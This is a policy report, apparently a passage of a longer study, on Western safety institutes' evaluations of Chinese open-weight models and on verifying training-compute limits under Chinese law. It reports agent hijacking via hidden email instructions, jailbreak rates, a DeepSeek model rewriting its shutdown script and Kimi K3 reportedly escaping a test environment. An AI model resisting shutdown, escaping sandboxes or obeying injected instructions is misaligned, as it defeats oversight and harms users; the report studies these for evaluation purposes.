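The American and British safety institutes published at least six tests of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. They mostly tested models whose weights were already public, so they did not need permission from anyone in China. The results provide good evidence of what these models can do and how easily people could misuse them, but almost none about unreleased models or how the developers trained the released ones.

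| Published | Tester | Chinese models | How the tester ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Local copies of the weights |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI did not say, but the weights were public |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI ran the model on cloud chips |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Weights from Hugging Face, on CAISI's own cloud servers |
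| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not through the developers' own services |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Almost certainly a hosted version, because the weights were not yet public |

### The first test of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally.

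The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

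The press release gives critics a reason to suspect bias. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI belongs to his department, which wants American companies to win. But other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, so CAISI would find it hard to hide invented results. It has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 on average.

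### How far behind the American models are they?

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 56.2% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, fairly close to GPT-5's 63.0%, but only 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also asked it political questions in four languages and measured the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI used Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B as a comparison, but none of the six tests evaluated a Qwen model in its own right.

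DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. To combine nine benchmarks into one score, CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing that treats models as students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

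CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results, from different benchmarks, suggested a lag of only two months. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but scored 44% on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Questions from a private test are much less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which is good evidence that it didn't pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It still had to choose what to include, and a different list could give a different lag.

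GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so at least one Chinese developer had avoided the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

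GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the testers worded a request. The model refused most of 30 requests that had an obviously malicious purpose. But it refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks, which involved writing attack code but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

Around the same time, UK AISI measured the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.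 UK AISI has more confidence in the short-task results because it has many short tasks but only a few simulated networks.

American officials seem to have tested a newer Z.ai model since then. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that NIST identified a model from Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The model was probably GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2 in July.

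### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Until then, outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, nevertheless published a joint test on 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

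The testers did not say whose servers they used or whether Moonshot knew about the test. They said the hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some of their hacking tests. So they had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models may not be meaningful.

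The more detailed results show a larger gap. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most severe kind of attack. The top American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the top American models averaged step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

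The test shows that institutes can produce a useful estimate within a week without the weights. But it had no visible effect on the release. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, along with a technical report and key infrastructure it used for training, according to the Xinhua article *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

### Are the comparisons fair?

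The American companies' services include filters and monitoring. CAISI left these protections on when it compared the models' safeguards, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without any. Z.ai could reasonably object that this is unfair to its own service, which may block requests that the model alone would answer. CAISI acknowledges that testing the service could give different results, especially for safeguards, but says it wanted to match what people get when they download the model and run it themselves.

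This is the right comparison for a bank deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 on its servers, but a poor guide to how the chatbot on Z.ai's website behaves. It also can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than the American companies trained theirs, because the American results reflect both the models' training and the filters around them.

A provider's safeguards can make a big difference to test results. In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the weights would therefore have overstated how often users of the online service encounter this behaviour, while testing only the service would have understated it for people who run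 the model privately.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and cited press reports that it had been prevented from publishing some assessments. His complaint about censorship fits the published record. Both 2025 evaluations include censorship results, but those of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not. Chinese law did not cause this gap, since CAISI had the weights and had already run a censorship test in Chinese.

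### Why the testers did not need permission

A foreign institute can download published weights without the developer's help and run the model on its own servers, where nobody in China can see the test questions or change the answers to make the model look better behaved. The downloaded weights also stay the same, so the institute can repeat a test on the same model months later.

Testers still depend partly on the developer's instructions. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it was running GLM-5.2 properly. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. A developer that published weights without usable instructions could make its model look weaker than it is.

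The institutes' published tests also omit much of what access to a model's weights makes possible. CAISI did not test versions of the models with their safety training removed, although it noted that anyone running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. None of the results described here come from reading a model's internal state or searching its weights for a backdoor. The institutes may do such work in private, since UK AISI has a Model Transparency team whose research requires weights.

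### What the tests could not reach

None of the tests examined a Chinese model before its launch, when the developer controls who has access. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Institutes that were not partners had to wait. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* illustrates the risk of inadequate testing before release with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though the official version has been withdrawn.

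The tests also did not cover models whose weights stay with the company, such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. More of the best Chinese models may soon fall into this group. Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model needs one approval for online use and a separate one for the release of its weights. ChinaTechNews describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

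- *L1:* the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedure.
- *L2:* the model at least matches the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must first reduce the risks, test the model without its filters and get approval from an ethics committee.
- *L3:* the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models in at least one of the four areas. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

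This is a sensible policy for preventing misuse, but it could mean that foreign institutes get weight access to every DeepSeek model except the most dangerous ones. DeepSeek has promised to publish a statement with future releases of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. An institute would then have to rely on a summary of tests it could not repeat.

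The Chinese government may impose similar limits. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect it to require a security review for the most advanced open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that state support for open weights may not last.

Facts about training are the hardest to obtain. DeepSeek says it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the final stage. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it admits that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models. But the House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models on a large scale and copy their abilities.

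If V3 writes like ChatGPT, an investigator cannot tell from the weights alone whether DeepSeek copied ChatGPT on purpose or downloaded web pages that quote it. The investigator would also need the training data and the records of how DeepSeek collected it.

The table separates the developer's part in each gap from what Chinese law adds.

| What the testers lacked | Would an uncooperative developer in any country cause this gap? | What Chinese law adds |
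|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Yes | Under the October 2026 draft, a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad |
| The weights of closed models | Yes | The same licence |
| Filters in the online service | No, because anyone can query a public service | Almost nothing |
| Internal test results | Yes | A security assessment, if officials have classified the results as important data |
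| Training data and user logs | Yes | Consent for much of the personal information, and often a security assessment |
| Records of the training run | Yes | A security assessment if they are important data, and under the draft a licence for some of the technology |

In five of the six rows, the developer's refusal is enough to cause the gap, and American developers could withhold the same material. None of the published test reports mentions a Chinese developer that wanted to share more but legally could not. So far, Chinese law has mattered less than the developers' having little incentive to offer more than they had already published. The law would become a much bigger obstacle if one of them decided to cooperate.

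The gap in tests of online filters is different because the institutes could close it themselves. CAISI chose not to query Z.ai's and DeepSeek's services, probably partly because doing so would have revealed private test questions to the companies. It could use new questions that it doesn't mind revealing, and compare the service's answers with those of the downloaded model.

### Joint tests by the network of institutes

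Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, founded the international network of safety institutes in November 2024. China did not join, although none of the laws described so far would have prevented it.

In its first joint exercise, the network tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. In a second exercise in early 2025, it tested France's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The members have some practice at testing in Chinese, but neither exercise used a Chinese model. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that they should test Chinese models in Chinese. They could do this without China joining the network, since Kimi's weights are public, though Chinese experts would probably notice mistranslated questions and misjudged answers that foreign testers miss.

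### Do open weights spread the ability to check models?

Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV-linked social media account, argues that by publishing weights, Chinese companies let many more people check whether AI is safe, because testing a model costs far less than training one.

The claim about cost is clearly correct. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one such attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rough calculation shows how small this is compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If a developer trained a model on 40 trillion tokens, an attempt with 100 million tokens needs

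(2 × 10^8) / (6 × 4 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^−7

of the training computation, or less than a millionth. Even a thousand attempts would need less than a thousandth.

Computing is only part of the cost of a good test. Experts had to build CAISI's private benchmarks and the simulated network, which would take a skilled human attacker about 20 hours to get through. To measure how far Chinese models lag behind, CAISI also used versions of the best American models with their external filters switched off, which the public cannot get. A university in Nairobi could cheaply repeat the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2, but it could not reproduce the whole assessment.

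In August 2026, according to Khanna, an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The July assessment by the two institutes contains nothing similar. This supports Yuyuan Tantian's argument, because different people try different things and some will find problems that the official testers missed.

The argument is much weaker for the other gaps. However cheap testing becomes, testers cannot use published weights to examine a model before its release, see the filters in an online service or find out where the training data came from. Open weights also make misuse cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If outside testers find a serious danger after the release, criminals will already have the weights.

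## Could a foreign body lawfully inspect a training run in China?

A foreign body could probably inspect a training run in China lawfully if the government and the developer agreed to it, and the inspectors worked inside China and took home little more than a yes or no. If they wanted to take home code, saved versions of the model or training data, the developer would probably need official approval, in some cases from two authorities. Nobody has reported a foreign inspection of a Chinese training run, so how officials would treat one can only be inferred from the wording of the laws. Many of the technical methods for such an inspection are also still only proposals.

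### What would an inspector check?

An inspector would want to know how much computation the run used, on which chips, and with what data and code. The inspector would also have to make sure that the developer's declared run produced the model.

Nobody can determine these facts from a finished model. The amount of computation, for example, depends partly on how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Nobody can work out that number from the weights, because the file is the same size whether the developer used 20 trillion tokens or 60 trillion. Test scores are only a rough guide to computation, because better data and methods let a developer reach the same scores with less.

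According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing happened as the developer describes it and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. The methods they discuss are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

### How the methods work

Under one inspection method, the developer declares its data centres, chips and training runs, and inspectors visit to count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites. The time a new chip takes to respond to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is,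 though someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

*Records of chip activity.* The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and when. Inspectors check parts of the register and add up the hours. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the developer has shown that it didn't carry one out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a test for idle chips in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy training a model can't reply in time. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

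During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the checkpoint produces a completely different string, and nobody can rebuild the checkpoint from the string. The developer gives the inspectors each string straight away and keeps the checkpoints. If it later shows them an altered checkpoint, the hash won't match the string they already have.

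*Re-running samples.* The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats the declared training from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one. Rounding differences between chips can prevent an exact match, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance. A dishonest developer might design code and data that pass the re-run even though its declaration is false, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

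The re-run can take place in a secure facility that releases only a pass or a fail. This could be a small cluster that both sides guard. It could also use "confidential computing", a security feature of some AI chips, so that only programs both sides have approved can run and neither side can see the other's secrets.

Inspectors could attach network taps to copy the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work. A simpler idea is to restrict the cables. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still answer chatbot users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to see any code.

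Inspectors can question engineers separately and look for contradictions, and a whistleblower programme can let staff report violations confidentially. Both work better if many people know about the violation and some of them are unwilling to lie.

Foreign governments can observe from outside China, using satellite images, public documents and whatever their intelligence agencies collect. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public sources as supplements to the other methods.

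### What the laws would mean for each method

The table applies to an inspection that the Chinese government has allowed and a developer that does not operate critical infrastructure. It includes the October 2026 draft as if the ministries had adopted it unchanged.

| Method | What a foreigner would see or take home | Data laws | Technology export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and chip count | Number, type and location of chips; size of the run | No clearance, unless officials have classified the figures as important data | Probably no licence |
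| Records of chip activity | From hourly totals to detailed logs | Security assessment if officials have classified them as important data | Probably no licence for totals; possibly one for detailed logs |
| Fingerprints of checkpoints | Short strings of characters | Almost certainly no clearance | No licence |
| Re-running samples abroad | Checkpoints, code and training data | Usually a security assessment because of the training data | Licence for the most advanced models and for the software of large clusters |
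| Re-running samples in a secure facility in China | Pass or fail | Almost certainly no clearance | Probably no licence |
| Visit to the data centre | Buildings, chips and cables; perhaps code on a screen | No clearance for looking; notes and photos are data | Probably no licence for looking at equipment; unclear for reading code |
| Network taps | Raw traffic, or only an alarm | Depends on whether raw traffic leaves China | Possibly a licence for raw traffic; probably none for an alarm |
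| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Risk under the espionage and state-secrets laws | Possibly a licence if staff explain restricted methods |
| Observation from outside | Satellite images and public documents | No clearance | No licence |

The ban on giving stored data to foreign law-enforcement bodies could add an approval requirement to almost every row. An inspectorate that could punish violations would very likely count as such a body, so the developer would need approval to hand over even a chip count. An agreement between governments could give this approval in advance.

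The legal risk of sharing *activity records* depends on how detailed they are. Hourly totals show how many chips were working, which an inspector needs to know but is of little use to a competitor. A log of every message between the chips could show how the developer divides a model across a cluster and recovers when chips fail, and the draft restricts this technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. 荣 writes that these draft items are mainly relevant to companies that export whole computing centres of this size or transfer the source code of the management system. Sharing a log does neither, but an official could argue that a very detailed log reveals the same secrets.

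*Network taps* are riskier because the traffic between chips during training can include pieces of the weights. If a tap sent this traffic to London, the developer would be exporting the model in pieces. The tap could instead analyse the traffic on the spot and report only mismatches. It would also have to block remote logins from abroad, which count as exports.

*Interviews* arguably fall outside the Data Security Law if engineers speak only from memory, because the law covers records. But an engineer who explains an unpublished training method may be transferring a technical secret, and state security officers could suspect both the engineer and the inspector of espionage. Most engineers would therefore want written permission from the government, and perhaps an official in the room, which would make them less likely to admit to a violation. Whistleblowers would be in much greater danger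 because they would be speaking without permission. Only China could make it lawful for them to speak, though a foreign government can promise them confidentiality.

Satellite images involve no export from China, but someone inside the country who collected electricity bills or delivery records for a foreign government could easily face espionage charges.

### Example: did a run stay below 10^26 operations?

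Suppose China and the United States agreed to limit training runs to 10^26 operations. Belfield wrote in 2024 that this number had become a standard threshold for additional scrutiny, and the October 2026 draft uses it too. A developer in Hangzhou declares a run that stayed below the limit. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters, of which it uses 200 billion for each token, and the developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, the run took about

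6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

The inspectors first check whether this fits the hardware. They have counted 20,000 chips, each of which can perform up to 10^15 operations per second. The developer says the chips averaged 40% of this speed, so the run should have taken

(6 × 10^25) / (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 87 days.

The cameras recorded the chips in the data centre for 120 days, and the declared run accounts for all but 33 of them. To exceed the limit, the developer would have needed another 4 × 10^25 operations, so the chips would have had to average 70% of their top speed for all 33 days, which is more than large training runs usually achieve. But many chips are about twice as fast at lower numerical precision, and 35% of that higher top speed would have been enough. The inspectors therefore have to check the 33 days as well as the declared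 run.

**Exporting the evidence.** The developer could send activity logs abroad, but it could have invented a consistent set, so the inspectors would need to re-run part of the training to check them. If the developer had divided the run into 2,000 stretches, the inspectors might ask for the checkpoints and data for 30 of them, along with the training code and the software that ran the cluster.

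The cluster has more than 10,000 chips, so under the draft the developer would need a licence to export the software that coordinates them. The 30 stretches contain about 750 billion tokens. If these came mostly from the web, they would almost certainly include the names of more than a million people, so the developer would also need a security assessment. The licence can take 45 working days and the assessment 57. If the developer had to finish one before starting the other, the two would take about five months, longer than the run. Until the ministries adopt the draft, the developer would probably only have to register the software.

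Whether the weights and training code also need a licence depends partly on whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations, which is what the inspectors are trying to find out. If the run stayed below that limit, the draft would restrict them only because of some other condition, such as a place in the global top ten. If the run exceeded it, the draft would restrict them, and a developer that applied for a licence on this ground would be admitting that it had broken the agreement.

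**Keeping the evidence in China.** The developer and the inspectors could instead do the following:

1. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint about once an hour and immediately sends its fingerprint to the inspectors. At 32 bytes each, 2,000 fingerprints take up 64 kilobytes.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose 30 stretches at random. They also check the first stretch, to make sure that the developer started from random numbers and not from a model it had already trained.
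3. The developer loads the checkpoints, code and data for these stretches into a secure facility in China. The facility confirms that the checkpoints match the fingerprints.
4. The facility re-runs the 31 stretches. With 1,000 trusted chips working at the same speed as the original ones, this takes about 27 days.
5. The facility reports a pass or a fail, and the inspectors take only this result home.

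If one stretch in ten were false, the random sample would have a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of missing them all. If a developer hid all the extra computation in a single stretch, the sample would almost certainly miss it, but the next fingerprint would be late. It would be due after an hour, and 4 × 10^25 operations would keep all 20,000 chips busy for 58 days. The inspectors would notice the delay, provided they receive the fingerprints during the run.

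For the remaining 33 days, the inspectors could use Belfield's puzzles to check that the chips were idle, but they would have to send the puzzles during those days. The developer would have to declare any other work it ran on the chips and let the facility re-run samples of it.

This version avoids most of the legal problems. The fingerprints and the result contain no personal information and no technology that a competitor could use, so the developer could probably send them as general data. If the developer's own staff operated the sealed machines, it would also avoid sharing the training data with the inspectors. After the test, the equipment would have to stay in China or be destroyed there, because it might still contain parts of the model.

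Choosing chips for the facility would be harder. American inspectors would probably trust American chips most, but Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced ones, as AsiaOne notes, and Chinese officials might suspect a backdoor. If the facility used Chinese chips, foreign experts would want to check them against the design files. The draft restricts AI chip design and, according to 荣, sets a fairly low threshold, covering advanced designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer. The Chinese government would let foreigners buy the finished chips but might not let them see the designs.

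The agreement would also have to specify whether later stages of training count towards the limit. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on the initial training run, think international rules may eventually have to concentrate on those later stages or on how developers use finished models.

### Is looking at a data centre an export?

According to Xie and Huang, MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves abroad. The ministry did not discuss foreigners who view technology in China and leave without a copy. Its registration rules suggest that such a visit is not an export, because the visitors gain neither ownership or control of the technology nor permission to use it abroad. But the ministry can demand registration in other cases by sending a notice, so it could easily bring an inspection under the rules.

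Inspectors could also take technology away in their memories. Nobody can memorise a checkpoint, which for the model in the example takes up 3 terabytes even at two bytes per parameter. But an experienced engineer could read a single page of code and remember a clever way of keeping a run going when chips fail. An official would therefore have little reason to treat counting chips as an export, but a fairly good reason to object to foreigners reading the cluster software.

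Inspectors could avoid this problem by dividing the work. Foreigners could count chips, inspect cables and check the seals on the equipment, while a machine or a Chinese team examined the code.

### Could Chinese inspectors do the work?

Chinese officials could inspect a Chinese data centre without exporting anything. Belfield proposes that national regulators supervise their own developers under shared rules, while an international agency monitors the regulators. The Chinese regulator could read the code, question the engineers and send the agency a short report.

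The American government might not believe that report. Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious attempts to cheat will come from well-resourced states, and here the inspectors would work for the state under suspicion. They might report honestly on a private company that had deceived its own government, but would be much less likely to do so if the government had ordered the secret run itself. China would have the same reason to doubt American inspectors in Texas.

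Foreigners could make the reports more credible without seeing any secrets. Most importantly, in the example, they could choose the 30 stretches themselves after the developer had handed over all the fingerprints, so that the Chinese team could not prepare a few convincing stretches in advance. Foreigners could also help to build and seal the machines. But they would still have to take the Chinese team's word for anything a machine could not check, such as whether an engineer seemed nervous in an interview.

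The two governments at least have a place to discuss shared rules. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. MOFCOM's spokesperson also said that China wants to work with other countries, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. If the dialogue led to an inspection agreement, provincial officials would have a good reason to grant export licences, since they have to consider China's international commitments.

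Outside checks also have some support in Chinese state-linked media. Yuyuan Tantian argues that objective standards require risk assessments that others can independently verify, and cites the limit of 10^26 operations as an example of a measurable standard. Its argument mainly concerns tests of open-weight models, but it applies even more strongly to a limit on computation, because no one can tell from published weights how much computation the training used.

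### How ready are the methods?

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries being inspected. They say inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but expect most of the methods they discuss to need years of research and development first.

They think re-running samples would be difficult because both sides would have to trust the same computers. Simple forms of confidential computing should be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. They are more optimistic about tamper-proof processors that sit next to the AI chips and check their work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Restricting the cables would probably need only minor changes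 to current technology.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. They are still cautious about the technical methods and consider interviews and whistleblower programmes closer to ready, though it is unclear how well these would work. These estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and a large research programme could have improved the technical methods since. Belfield expects building the international institutions to take years or decades.

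Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. In China, that extra access would make an inspection legally harder. Until a secure facility can reliably check code and checkpoints by itself, foreign inspectors who want strong evidence will have to read code and question engineers. Chinese law gives the developer and its staff the least protection for these activities.

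## Have foreign inspectors in other fields got past the same laws?

American audit inspectors have got past these laws. China refused them full access for over a decade, then let them read complete audit files in 2022, a year after the Data Security Law took effect. They were still inspecting in October 2026. The United States got this access by threatening to remove Chinese companies worth more than a trillion dollars from its stock exchanges, and by agreeing that Chinese regulators would hand over the files and join the interviews. In medicine, China lets some research data leave through supervised channels but keeps tight control of genetic data.

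### Why China kept audit inspectors out

A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an outside auditor check its accounts. The auditor's working papers record what it checked and the evidence it found. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of an auditing firm's past audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They do this in more than 50 jurisdictions.

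China was an exception. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission limited American access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began pilot inspections in 2016, but the PCAOB soon judged that it was not seeing enough, and the talks stalled.

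The head of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) said in June 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators (Caixin Global 2020), and the CSRC said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019. By April 2020 it had handed over papers on 14 companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S.* That is very few compared with the roughly 200 Chinese companies listed in the United States in 2022. A regulator also needs to choose the files itself, because it cannot judge the other audits from files that someone else selected.

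### The threat of delisting

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting auditors "completely". If the PCAOB finds that this is so for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, must ban trading in the companies that use those auditors.

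The PCAOB made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. By late September 2022, the SEC had identified 163 Chinese companies that could eventually face a ban. The first bans were due in 2024. Congress was considering a bill to bring them forward by a year, and in December 2022 it shortened the period before a ban from three years to two.

The Chinese companies at risk were worth about $1.3 trillion, so their government had a strong reason to negotiate. The auditors could not have solved the problem themselves, because obeying the American regulator without permission would have broken Chinese rules.

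### The August 2022 agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone who worked on the audits.

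The governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. Each described it separately, and their accounts differ in emphasis. The table draws on comparisons by the Congressional Research Service and Hogan Lovells.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the audits | The PCAOB chooses without Chinese input | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
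| Documents | Complete papers, with nothing blacked out | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | Direct access to all the auditors' staff involved | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors view some data, such as personal details, under a "view only" procedure, but can keep what they need | Special procedures apply, and audit papers do not usually contain state secrets |

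Both accounts can be true, because the Americans could choose a file freely and still receive it from a Chinese official. This arrangement also avoided breaching the ban on giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies, since the Chinese authorities handed over the data themselves. Hogan Lovells understood that the CSRC was treating the agreement as a channel that complied with the Data Security Law and the personal information law, and advised auditors in China not to answer the Americans directly. The CSRC did not say whether sensitive papers would also need a security assessment.

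The agreement left companies one way to keep secrets from the inspectors. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) notes that the CSRC made the listed companies primarily responsible for protecting sensitive information. A company might therefore withhold a document from its own auditor, which would keep it out of the working papers, and the PCAOB would not see it even with full access to those papers.

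### The first inspections in Hong Kong

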